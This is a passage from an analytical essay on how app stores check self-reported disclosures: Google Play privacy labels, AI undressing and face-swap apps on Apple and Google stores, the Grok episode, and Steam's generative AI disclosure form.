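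The researchers also found developers who declared too much. More than 3,500 apps listed at least six of the seven purposes for every type of data they collected. One app, ARknet, claimed to collect users' purchase history for "developer communications", which means sending them news about the app. Ticking every box protects a developer from being accused of leaving something out, and a traffic test will never detect it, but users learn very little from such a label. An AI developer could do the same by listing every risk anyone has thought of.

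Some forms look inconsistent. According to the paper, 40% of apps declared that they neither collect nor share data but do encrypt it in transit. That could be accurate if the only data they send is exempt from disclosure. Still, Google could easily use the form to ask these developers for an explanation.

The team also emailed 3,500 developers. The replies suggest that developers often care more about getting the form accepted than about getting it right, and some described ways around Google's review. This fits with the confusion behind many of the wrong labels on Apple's store. Labels changed more than on Apple's store, though, with about 40% of apps changing theirs at least once in that first year.

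Google could test every app it lists with a service it already offers developers. The service, called Checks, monitors an app's permissions and network traffic and, according to Khandelwal and colleagues, gives the developer evidence when these don't match the form. This is close to the test Arkalakis and colleagues ran, but Google offers it to developers as a way to prepare for review.

### The same app in two stores

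A store can also compare a developer's label with the one the same developer wrote for the other store. In *Comparing Privacy Labels of Applications in Android and iOS* (2023), the same team matched 165,000 apps across the two stores, using their names, privacy policies and developers' websites. About 100,000 had labels in both. After translating the two forms into a common set of categories, the researchers found that most of the apps had labels that disagreed. (The abstract puts the share at 60% or more and the introduction at 51.5%.)

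This check takes very little time or equipment because the labels are public. Four ordinary computers collected the details of 2.49 million Android apps in one to two days.

But an app's Apple and Google labels can disagree without either being wrong. The iOS and Android versions may contain different SDKs. The two companies also have different disclosure rules. If an app has an optional feedback form that asks for an email address, Apple may let the developer leave the address off the label, while Google's definition of collection has no such exemption. A developer who followed both sets of rules would then publish two different labels.

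### Mozilla's review and the Spanish audit

In a 2023 report, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the Data Safety labels of 40 of the most popular apps, half of them free and half paid, with the apps' privacy policies. According to Arkalakis's summary, the label and the policy disagreed in about 80% of the apps, and in 40% the differences were serious enough for a grade of "Poor".

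Google replied that Mozilla had confused company-wide privacy policies, which cover many products, with labels that describe a single app. The objection is reasonable, since a retailer's policy might mention the cameras in its shops, which don't belong in the label for its app. However, Google's own *Developer Program Policy* (2026) requires a label to be consistent with the app's privacy policy "where relevant". If comparing labels with policies is too crude a way to grade apps, it is hard to see how Google could enforce that rule.

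*Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, July 2026) reported results that make the choice of yardstick look even more important. The researchers collected popular commercial apps and apps from public bodies, such as city councils, from the Spanish version of Google Play, and managed to run 2,611 of them. Each ran for five minutes on a Xiaomi phone, untouched for the first two minutes and tapped at random by a program for the next three. The researchers searched the traffic for a list of known values and had a language model list the kinds of data each privacy policy mentioned.

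They could then compare labels, policies and traffic:

- Of 2,441 apps with a label, 188 (7.7%) sent something the label left out.
- Of 2,187 apps with a usable policy, 491 (22.5%) sent something the policy left out.
- Of 2,047 apps with both documents, 1,451 (70.8%) had a label and a policy that disagreed.

A newspaper could report that Google's labels are mostly accurate or mostly wrong, depending on whether it cited the first number or the last.

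### Why the figures are so far apart

| Study | What the researchers compared labels with | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Function calls and traffic, five minutes | 81% of almost 5,000 |
| Moran and colleagues | Traffic, five minutes | 7.7% of 2,441 |
| Moran and colleagues | Privacy policy, read by a language model | 70.8% of 2,047 |
| Mozilla | Privacy policy | About 80% of 40 |
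| Khandelwal and colleagues | Apple's label for the same app | 51.5%, or at least 60%, of about 100,000 |

Much of the spread in results comes from what each team compared the label with. A privacy policy usually covers more data practices than the app carries out, while five minutes of traffic captures only some of them. Of the Spanish apps with a usable policy, 43% sent no personal data during the test, so they could not have failed a comparison with traffic.

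A mismatch with a policy also doesn't always count against the label. In 52.4% of the Spanish apps, the policy mentioned data that the label did not, and in 25.4% the label declared something the policy omitted. Some apps had both problems, but in about 18% the only mismatch was that the label disclosed more, which points to a problem with the policy rather than the label.

Test length can't explain why one team found errors in 81% of apps and another in 7.7%, since both ran each app for five minutes. How they used that time may explain a little of the difference. Arkalakis and colleagues explored each app's screens systematically, while the Spanish test used random taps for three minutes. Labels may also have improved between 2023 and 2026. The public-sector apps probably didn't lower the Spanish figure by much, because their error rate (7.1%) was close to the commercial apps' rate (7.9%).

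Definitions probably matter more. Most of the 81% comes from the collection test, which counted data that an app read but may never have sent. Moran and colleagues counted only data that left the phone. This difference doesn't explain the 44% of apps that failed the sharing test, which was based on traffic, as Moran and colleagues' test was.

The number of data categories makes a big difference here. The best example is the build number, which identifies the version of a phone's software. In the Spanish audit, it appeared in 90% of transmissions that contained personal data. Arkalakis treats an undeclared build number as an error under "Device or other IDs". But Google defines that category as identifiers that relate to an individual device, browser or app. Many phones share the same build number, so a developer could reasonably leave it out.

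When Moran and colleagues compared traffic with policies, they put the build number in a category called "computer information". The build number and the phone's model name together made up more than 95% of what the policies left out. Their comparison with labels covered fewer categories, and "computer information" does not appear among the label errors they report. They warn that this limits what can be concluded from the 7.7%. A decision about the build number alone could therefore turn a large share of labels from accurate to false.

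Of these figures, I would use 7.7% as the minimum estimate of how often labels omit data, because it counts only data that left the phone and that the form has a clear place for.

The 70.8% isn't an estimate of false labels, and the 81% mixes false labels with disputed ones. The true error rate under Google's own rules could be well above 7.7%, but none of these studies measures it. A store would have to settle questions like how to treat the build number before it could enforce accuracy, and only Google can settle them for its own form.

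### Cheap checks by language models

Comparing documents is attractive mainly because language models have made it cheap. Moran and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to list the kinds of data each policy mentions. They tested it on two sets of expert-annotated policies, machine-translated into all 24 official EU languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.91 and 0.94 in every language. The larger gpt-oss model scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on one of the two sets, at one-fiftieth to one-fortieth of the cost.

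At the prices in the paper, a store could afford to have a model read every app's privacy policy. If an average policy, with instructions, comes to 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), reading the policies for 1.1 million apps would cost about $330 with gpt-oss or $16,500 with GPT-4o, plus a smaller sum for the answers. Staff would still have to deal with whatever the model flagged.

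Small errors would add up across the six policy categories used in the Spanish comparison of labels with policies. As a rough guide, if a model is right about each category 93% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right for about 65% of policies. Not every mistake would create a false mismatch, but some of the 70.8% mismatch rate may well come from the model's errors.

Language coverage is a more practical benefit. Of the 467 public-sector apps with a usable policy, 465 had theirs in Spanish, so a tool that read only English would have missed nearly all of them. Almost half of these apps sent data that their policy didn't mention, compared with 15% of the commercial apps.

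Reading privacy policies better doesn't solve the problem seen on Apple's store, where labels that agreed with the policy were no more accurate than the rest. But a store could use a model to compare the policy with the label when a developer submits the form. If only the policy mentions location, for example, the store could ask the developer which is right. Each check would cost a fraction of a cent, and a wrong flag would waste only a minute of the developer's time.

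### The badge for an outside security review

Developers can also pay a laboratory from Google's approved list to test an app against a mobile security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. If the app passes, the developer can display an "Independent security review" badge in the Data Safety section. The laboratories must meet ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent.

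The badge does not confirm the developer's claims about data, though users could easily think it does because it appears beside them. Google warns developers that the review "may not be scoped to verify" that their declarations are accurate and complete. An app could store passwords safely, encrypt everything it sends, and earn the badge while its developer sells users' locations without declaring it.

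Few apps have the security review badge. Google's help page gives no total, but in September 2023 Arkalakis found the badge on 27 of 3,953 popular apps, or 0.7%. Nine of the 27 (33%) had errors in their labels by the researchers' strict definitions, compared with 81% of all apps. But the sample is tiny, and developers who pay for a security review are probably more careful to begin with. In March, 16 of 34 apps with the badge had errors.

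Extending the review to the label looks feasible. Arkalakis points out that OWASP's testing guide already describes how to identify the private information an app discloses, and the laboratory would already be running the app. Payment is a more awkward problem, since a laboratory that fails too many apps may lose customers to a more lenient one. Google has some control over this because it can choose the laboratories. A store that wanted outside testers for AI safety claims could copy the arrangement, but it would need to state on the badge which claims the tester had checked.

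### Google's 2026 clarification on third-party AI

Google's rules have long made developers responsible for what other companies' code does with their users' data. In July 2026, Google added a sentence to its *User Data* policy extending this responsibility to "third-party AI integrations (such as products, services, code)". The responsibility includes complying with the rules on limited use, disclosure and consent.

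The change is smaller than it may sound, because Google listed the sentence as a clarification in its notice to developers and added that its "enforcement standards and practices remain the same". Google also used the notice to promote an open-source tool that helps a developer's AI assistant check code against Google Play's policies before submission. Like Checks, the tool relies on the developer to do the checking.

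Google has one power that resembles a records audit. If an app contains an SDK that collects personal data by default, Google can give the developer two weeks to produce evidence that the app properly explains the collection and asks for consent. This power could be useful when an AI company's code is inside the app, but it is less clear whether it would cover an AI service that the developer's own server contacts.

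The exemption for service providers creates another gap. Suppose a language-learning app sends users' voice recordings to an AI company, which corrects their pronunciation. If the AI company processes the recordings only on the developer's instructions, it is a service provider, and the label must list the recordings as collected but not as shared. If the company also uses them to train its own models, it is presumably no longer acting only for the developer, and the label should list them as shared unless another exemption applies. The app sends the same data in both cases, so to tell them apart Google would have to read the developer's contract with the AI company and find out whether the AI company follows it.

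## AI undressing apps in the Apple and Google stores

A "nudify" app, which uses AI to undress people in photos, is much easier to recognise than a false privacy label. Anyone can upload a picture and look at the result, whereas checking a label can require a modified phone and settling what the label's terms mean. Both stores had rules against nudify apps before 2026. Google banned apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. Apple had a vaguer rule against "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Both stores listed nudify apps anyway, and the difficulty of checking can't fully explain why.

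### What a search for "nudify" turned up

The Tech Transparency Project, a US non-profit that investigates large technology companies, published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January 2026. The group searched each store for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, as well as apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared.

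The testers used AI-generated photos of women who don't exist. In apps that edited pictures or made videos, they uploaded a photo of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her. In face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another's body, they tried to put the woman's face on a nude. They used only free features, and if an app had no free features, they looked at the templates it advertised on its home screen.

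They found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a woman naked, partly naked or in a bikini. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue over their lifetimes. Those totals include people who used the apps for cartoons or professional headshots, so they are a poor measure of how many people made fake nudes.

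Some of the apps did this despite their own rules against it. DreamFace's terms of service prohibit sexually explicit content, but the app made a video depicting a clothed woman as dancing topless as soon as the testers asked for one. Another app, AI Dress Up, detected the nudity and blurred the picture, but it displayed a warning about adult content with a "tap to view" option that removed the blur.

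After receiving the list, Apple said it had removed 28 apps (the Tech Transparency Project counted 27) and warned other developers. Two of the apps later returned after their developers fixed the problems, according to ForkLog. Google told CNBC that it had suspended several apps, and hours later it had removed 31. Confirming the breach took very little time once someone had named the apps.

### The counts later in 2026

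In April the Tech Transparency Project published a follow-up, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, for which it tested the top ten results for each of seven search terms. In Apple's store, 18 of 46 apps (39%) could undress women or put them in scanty clothing, as could 20 of 49 (41%) in Google's.

The stores were also promoting some of these apps. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advert for one, and Apple itself sells all the advertising in its store. When the testers typed "AI NS", Apple's autocomplete suggested "image to video ai nsfw". Google showed a row of sponsored apps, including one with a template called "AI remove clothes".

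Some apps showed signs of improvement. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, which had all produced nudes for the January report, now refused to, although they would still put a woman in a bikini. The Tech Transparency Project thinks the bikini images violate Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people, but the maker of Kindroid, a companion app, replied that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition".

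In the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published in October, testers posed as a 13-year-old boy. They set up two accounts in each store, one with parental controls, and tested the first 15 results for 14 search terms. By then both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but "face swap" and "AI photo editor" still worked. The four accounts could download 135 apps between them. With parental controls on, the Apple account could download 24 and the Google account 51, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026).

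| 2026 report | Apps found | Removed by Apple | Removed by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 28 | 31 |
| April | 18 of 46 results at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | 15 | 7 |
| October | 135 across both stores | 25 | 6 |

The October removals happened during the study. They stopped new downloads, but the removed apps still worked on the test phones that already had them.

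These counts can't show whether the number of undressing apps doubled during the year, because the search terms and the number of results tested changed each time. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) also notes that the 135 include apps that only add bikinis or lingerie. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, over 30 times the revenue of the January group, probably because the broader search terms brought in large mainstream photo and video editors. In all three reports, outsiders found apps by searching the stores that the stores' own staff had missed or left alone.

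### Age ratings that developers write themselves

An app's age rating is also a self-reported disclosure, because both stores base it on what the developer says about the app. For an AI image editor, the rating is in effect a claim about which images the model will not generate.

Many of these claims were false. DreamFace was rated 13 and over in Google's store and nine and over in Apple's. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* notes that some of the January apps had an Apple age rating of four and over. In April, 31 apps were rated suitable for minors.

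A Google spokesperson replied in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the age ratings on Google Play. But if the coalition's rating is based on the developer's description of the app, a developer who leaves out the nudity will still get a child-friendly rating.

A wrong age rating probably does more harm than a wrong privacy label, because parental controls use age ratings to decide what a child can install, while privacy labels trigger few automatic actions. 商傳媒 described a face-swap app that was rated for ages four and over although its advertising icon depicted oral sex. A 13-year-old's account could subscribe to the app, and the linked parent account received no notice.

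A consistency check would have caught some of these. An app called "Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat" was rated 16 and over until the Tech Transparency Project contacted its developer, who raised the rating to 18 and renamed the app. Software could easily flag a name like that.

### Apps that look harmless on the store page

Most cases aren't so obvious. In May 2026, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng published a more systematic test, *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. They collected 420 apps by searching both stores for "face swap". Many had no such feature, worked only with the developer's own pictures, or crashed, which left 155 that let users combine two images of their choice.

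The researchers tested each of the 155 apps by hand with four pairs of AI-generated images, one pair each for a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned woman, a light-skinned man and a dark-skinned man. Each pair had a clothed image for the face and a nude one for the body. If an app gave an unclear error, they tried again with only clothed images to find out whether the app was blocking nudity or was broken.

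Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) made the nude image for all four pairs, 30 refused all four, and 16 refused some. The failure rate was higher at Apple, where 68 of 85 apps made the image for all four pairs, than at Google, where 41 of 70 did.

The store pages did not show which apps were unsafe. None of the descriptions mentioned undressing, and the researchers found no significant link between an app's safety and its popularity or the uses it advertised. 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* reported in 2025 that face-swap apps that look harmless in Apple's store were being advertised, on platforms Apple doesn't control, as able to make sexual images. A store could check those adverts for warning signs, but otherwise it has to run the app to find out whether it is unsafe.

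A store's test also has to use more than one photo. Half of the 16 inconsistent apps failed only on a dark-skinned person. Reface, the most popular app in the sample with over 100 million Android installs, refused three of the pairs but accepted the pair with the dark-skinned man. Its lawyer told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it "in full compliance". Google's finding and the Project's could both be honest, since a reviewer who uploaded only a photo of a light-skinned woman would have seen a refusal.

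An app store can test whether an app produces nudity, but neither the store nor the app can determine from a photo whether the person in it has consented. Because the stores' rules already cover sexual content in general, the stores don't need to establish consent before acting.

Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's better result may come from its policy, which requires generative AI apps to block forbidden content. Apple had no specific rule of this kind at the time. This explanation is plausible, but the difference could also reflect which store developers choose to publish in. Google's rule is also not well enforced, since 59% of the tested apps fail it.

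### Twelve minutes per submission

The best public evidence on Apple's review capacity comes from *Epic v. Apple*, the antitrust case brought by the maker of Fortnite. At the 2021 trial, Apple reported having about 500 human reviewers for about 100,000 submissions a week. If every reviewer spent a full 40-hour week reviewing and no submission needed a second person, each submission would get an average of 12 minutes. With 30 hours of reviewing a week, the average would be nine minutes.

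The volume has grown since. Apple received about 7.8 million submissions in 2024, or roughly 150,000 a week, according to its transparency report. It rejected 1.9 million of them and removed about 82,500 apps from the store. If Apple still had 500 reviewers, each submission would get about eight minutes.

Google said it blocked 1.75 million rule-breaking apps from being published in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. The Epic record has no comparable staff figure for Google, so the same calculation isn't possible.

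With rejection counts this large, both companies can fairly say that they block a great deal, but the counts don't show how many bad apps got through.

In eight minutes, a reviewer can upload one photo to a face-swap app and look at the result, but probably can't try four pairs, get past a paywall and explore every menu. But eight minutes is an average, and a store can spend longer on an AI image editor than on a calculator update. Testing all 420 face-swap apps for half an hour each would take 210 hours, about 1% of one week's work for 500 reviewers.

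Buying access would also be cheap. Of the 155 apps sampled, 78 charged for the feature, at average prices between $5.30 and $7.61, so access to all 78 would cost around $440. The stores run the payment systems and could give their own testers free access.

Hidden features are harder for reviewers to catch. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites found in November. The apps looked like innocent tools and revealed a deepfake interface after installation. Apple removed 19 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Because an app can load its screens from the developer's server, a reviewer and a customer may see different things in the same file. Longer reviews won't help much with that. Apple and Google would need to check apps again later with an ordinary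 phone and a new account, as the Tech Transparency Project did.

### X and Grok

Neither store removed the most famous offender, Grok, a chatbot that is built into the social network X and also has its own app. In early January 2026, X users were getting Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photos. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and the Grok app until Elon Musk, who controls them, had dealt with the problem. According to *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, doing nothing would undercut the companies' claims in public and in court about how safe their stores are.

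Both apps remained available, and Apple said very little. Its account became public later, when NBC News obtained a letter that Apple had sent the senators on 30 January. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple had found that both apps violated its rules and asked for a plan to improve moderation. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then decided that a revised X had largely solved the problem but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app, then approved a later version of Grok.

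Apple did have leverage over a large developer, xAI, which changed Grok several times that month, limiting image editing to paying users and restricting edits of real people. Regulators in several countries were also investigating, so the changes can't be credited to Apple alone. NBC found that users could initially get around some of these restrictions by rewording a request. In the April tests, both the iPhone and Android versions of Grok refused to undress women in uploaded photos.

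Apple used this leverage late, though. According to 9to5Mac, it contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage. It also negotiated in private, while many smaller apps on the January list were gone within hours or days. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes the suspicion that both stores treat rich developers leniently. The letter partly counters that suspicion, as does the fact that Apple also gave some small developers a warning and a chance to fix their apps. Removing X would have affected a huge number of people who had never made a fake nude, which is a decent reason to try a threat first. But a private threat doesn't warn users or show other developers what Apple won't allow.

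The fix covered the Grok app but not every use of the model behind it. Uncensored AI, the chat app rated 16 and over, sent its users' pictures to xAI, and in April it produced a topless image on request. Its developer said they "had no idea" Grok could do this and tightened the settings. A store can get one app fixed while the same model still produces the blocked images through another company's app.

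### What the stores gain and lose

Commissions give Apple and Google a financial incentive to carry these apps, but probably a small one. The companies take up to 30% of in-app purchases, and 56% of the unsafe apps in the face-swap audit required an in-app purchase, compared with 30% of the safe apps. But their share of the January group's $117 million would be at most about $35 million, spread over several years and two companies, and Apple alone takes in more than that in an average hour.

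For the October group, however, a 30% commission on $3.9 billion would be nearly $1.2 billion, so a store that banned whole categories of AI image editor would lose a lot of money. A store that only required those apps to block nudity would keep most of it, because most customers presumably want something else. The developer of AI Dress Up released an Android update with stronger filters on the day it answered the Tech Transparency Project's questions. Commission therefore better explains why stores don't ban face-swap apps than why they don't test them.

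Selling ads for these apps brings in some extra income but is also quite embarrassing. Apple can say that a developer deceived its reviewers, but it has a harder time explaining why it then sold that developer the top spot in search results for "deepfake".

Antitrust law gives Apple reasons both to remove undressing apps and to hesitate. Apple defends its control over what iPhone users can install partly by saying that its review keeps them safe, and in *Epic v. Apple* the judge accepted security as a legitimate reason for that control. Every undressing app in the store weakens that argument. But Apple risks a lawsuit when it removes a rival's product. X and xAI were already suing Apple when the Grok scandal broke, having alleged in August 2025 that Apple's App Store rankings and its partnership with OpenAI held back competitors such as Grok. There is no public evidence that the lawsuit made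 Apple more cautious, but a company in that position has good reason to document each step and to remove the app only as a last resort.

Apple and Google's legal exposure over the images themselves grew during the year. In May, EPIC (2026), a US privacy group unrelated to Epic Games, joined a coalition of 55 organisations asking state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent them cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), California law covers those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making of such images, and victims can sue third parties that help. The city attorney gave the companies 28 days to respond and argued that they had been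 warned for almost a year about processing payments for these apps. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

Each time an outside investigation names specific apps, it becomes harder for a store to claim it didn't know about them, and reading the list takes the store little effort.

Apple and Google say they ban these apps and act when they find them. Google says it investigates violations that it detects or that others report, and that it has suspended apps and restricted search terms. Apple blames "bait-and-switch", where a developer adds the forbidden feature after review. That explains the November network well, but not ordinary face-swap apps, which can make a nude without a secret feature, or the apps that advertised undressing templates on their home screens.

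Apple changed its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Apps must now actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. Developers who hide an app's real purpose during review can lose both the app and their place in Apple's developer programme (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). The new rules give Apple a firmer basis for demanding a filter from a face-swap app that never advertises nudity, but Apple still has to upload a photo to find out whether the filter works.

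## Steam's generative AI disclosure form

Since January 2024, Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI. Before that, it had kept some games that used generative AI off the store. According to TechPowerUp, a developer complained in 2023 that Valve had twice rejected a game over "fairly obviously AI-generated" material because the developer didn't own the necessary rights. Valve relaxed its policy when it introduced the form, saying the change would let it "release the vast majority of games" that use AI (PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*).

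The form is part of a questionnaire that developers complete before Valve reviews a game. Valve's *Content Survey* divides AI content into two kinds:

- Pre-generated content is anything the developer made with AI tools before release, such as art or sound. The developer promises that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing and that it matches its marketing.
- Live-generated content is anything AI creates while the game is running, such as the replies of a character that players can talk to. The same promises apply, and the developer must also describe the guardrails that stop the AI from producing illegal content.

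Valve publishes much of each answer on the game's store page. The description of guardrails is fully an AI safety disclosure, while the rest of the form mostly covers how the developer made the game.

### What reviewers compare with the answers

Valve's team compares the answers with the store page and the build, the playable version the developer uploads. According to Valve's *Review Process*, reviewers install the game on a wiped computer, play it, and check that the advertised languages, features and screenshots match the game. In November 2026 Valve added that reviewers also check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use (The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026)).

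For many claims, this tests how the game actually behaves. A reviewer who selects German and gets English, for example, has caught a false statement. But a finished picture doesn't reliably show how it was made. In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people played short Super Mario Bros. and Sokoban levels and could barely tell which ones were AI-made. Valve's reviewers may be better at spotting AI art, but suspecting that a developer used AI doesn't prove it. They can catch a form left blank for a game with obvious signs of AI art, such as six-fingered characters, or a form that contradicts the store page, but probably not much else.

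Valve's reviewers are also behind. VGC's *Steam says it’s ‘running behind’ when reviewing pre-release games* (2026) reported that reviews in November were taking up to 12 business days instead of the usual three to five, largely because so many games failed and needed another review. Some developers had submitted builds that nobody had ever launched through Steam.

Still, Valve handles far fewer products than Apple does. Developers released just over 20,000 games on Steam in 2025, or about 400 a week. Playing each new game for an extra hour would take about ten full-time staff, but it wouldn't show whether a person or an AI made the art.

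After approval, developers can't change their answers without contacting Steam Support. This stops them from quietly deleting a disclosure, but it creates extra work for honest developers whose updates add AI art.

### Content that doesn't exist yet

A reviewer can fairly easily tell that a game generates content during play, because a character answers whatever the player types and the game either contacts an outside AI service or has a model among its files. Checking whether the guardrails work is much harder, because the content they are supposed to block doesn't exist until a player prompts the game to generate it.

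Suppose a reviewer sends 60 messages to an AI innkeeper, and one message in 1,000 produces an illegal reply. The reviewer has about a 6% chance of seeing one. If 10,000 players then send 60 messages each, the innkeeper will produce about 600 illegal replies. Some players will also try much harder than the reviewer did to get around the filter. The company that supplies the model can also change it without anyone uploading a new build of the game.

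Valve therefore relies on the developer's description before release and on players' reports afterwards. Players can report illegal live-generated content with a button in Steam's overlay, a menu that opens on top of a running game. Valve's staff assess the reports, and developers who break the rules risk having their game removed, according to *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, an interview from the Swedish patent office (PRV).

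Player reports work best when the AI generates content that shocks someone who didn't ask for it, because a player who deliberately got a game to generate illegal images is unlikely to report them.

### Banning what Valve can't check

Valve does not allow games with "Adult Only Sexual Content" to generate sexual content with AI during play, though they may use pre-generated AI art. Valve says its review of adult games aims to enforce legal limits, respect developers' creative freedom and meet customers' expectations. It says live generation could undermine these goals and that the legal and customer risks are too great "at this time".

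The ban makes review easier because reviewers only have to find out whether an adult game generates sexual content during play, not whether its filter would block every illegal request. Apple and Google instead allowed face-swapping in apps and relied on filters, but most of the apps researchers tested failed to block nudity.

The ban hurts developers whose filters would have worked. It also leaves a gap, because players may be able to talk an AI character in an ordinary game into producing sexual content. For those games, Valve must still rely on guardrails and reports.

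### The January 2026 rewrite

The original form covered code as well as art and sound, and developers had trouble deciding what counted. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* quotes borderline examples from one of its writers, including a few snippets of code from Claude, concept art the public never sees, and a spreadsheet that a marketing employee made with ChatGPT.

In January 2026 Valve rewrote the form to exclude most of these. According to Hitmarker's *Valve has relaxed its rules for disclosing generative AI use*, the form now states that efficiency gains from AI-powered tools "are not the focus of this section". It covers AI content that ships with the game and that players consume, such as artwork, sound, narrative and translation. It also covers AI content on the store page and in marketing.

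This makes the disclosure somewhat easier to check, because a reviewer can look at the artwork in a build, while Valve had no way to observe whether a programmer used a coding assistant. But an artist who paints over an AI-generated sketch still has to guess whether the result counts.

Developers can also be as vague as they like. Bazzaz and Cooper cite Zhang's study of 584 disclosures from games released in 2024. The disclosures ranged from a single vague phrase to a detailed explanation. A statement such as "we used AI for some images" would be very hard to prove false.

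### Does the label make sense?

The label's best-known critic is Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a rival store. In November 2025 he argued that an AI tag makes no sense for game stores because nearly all future games will involve AI. In June 2026 he called Valve's requirement irresponsible and said it makes success much harder for developers. By October he was comparing AI statements to "mandatory political essays" (McFerran, 2026, *Epic's Tim Sweeney Doesn't Think Gamers Have a Right to Know*).

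The composer Joris de Man replied that gamers have a right to know, and the developer Mike Bithell called arguing for less-informed customers "a wild stance". In a March 2026 GamesIndustry.biz survey, 88.4% of game workers also supported disclosure, although nearly half disagreed with Valve about which uses of AI must be disclosed (Chen, 2026, *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*).

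Sweeney is right that a yes-or-no label would give customers almost no information if every game carried it, but about half of new Steam releases still don't. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a community analysis of 63,600 games that found the share of new releases with a disclosure rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. A yes-or-no label is most informative when about half of products carry it, if developers answer honestly. If the share keeps rising, Valve could keep the label useful by asking developers which parts of a game AI made.

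Other counts are lower. For 2025, Bazzaz and Cooper put the share at 10.3%, while *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) cites a figure of 20% for releases up to July. The 10.3% figure is probably too low, because Bazzaz and Cooper's list has 5,970 games with a disclosure, but they note that more than 10,000 had one by February 2026.

### Do players punish disclosure?

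Sweeney's claim about lost success is partly testable, because Steam's reviews are public and each one either recommends the game or doesn't.

Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 reviews in English, about a third of them for games with an AI disclosure. The rest were for 5,186 games that players had tagged for procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from rules. Reviewers recommended the games with an AI disclosure 68.4% of the time and the procedural games 86.3%.

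Some of that gap comes from differences in price, in how long reviewers had played, and in how many games were in early access, meaning on sale before they were finished. After adjustment for these differences, the odds ratio was 0.63. For paid games, that is roughly the difference between recommendation rates of 87% and 81%. Free games with AI did much worse, with a recommendation rate of 50.1% against 83.1% for free procedural games.

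Games with the label get worse reviews, but these numbers don't show that the label is the reason. A developer who uses AI to make a game cheaply may make a worse game, and players would dislike the extra fingers and robotic voices even without a notice on the store page.

Open hostility to AI seems to explain little of the gap. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mention AI at all. Of these, 49.5% recommend the game, but leaving them out raises the rate for AI games only from 68.4% to about 69.3%. The other 17 points must come from weaker games, differences between the two groups, or a dislike of AI that reviewers didn't state.

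Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, compared games that had an AI disclosure with games that had none, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. Of 602 games, they used only the 89 with at least 30 negative reviews, 70 with a disclosure and 19 without. They searched the negative reviews for terms such as "AI-generated", "stolen" and "lazy", although "lazy" is also a common complaint about games that have nothing to do with AI. The rate of matches was 22.3% for games with a disclosure and 17.2% for games without one. With so few games, the difference of about five percentage points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −3 to 13).

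Madanamootoo and Alla found a larger gap. The median game with a disclosure had 85.9% positive reviews, compared with 97.8% for games without one. But every game in the second group scored above 80%, so they were unusually well liked, and the researchers themselves say the gap can't be read as an effect of disclosure. They also took their groups from Wiesinger's published data, so this isn't independent confirmation. (Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI planning tools to game developers.)

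Experiments outside gaming provide better evidence about causation. Bazzaz and Cooper cite thirteen by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed using AI for a task earned less trust than people who didn't. The experiments involved professors, analysts and other professionals, so the size of the effect may be different for a $10 game.

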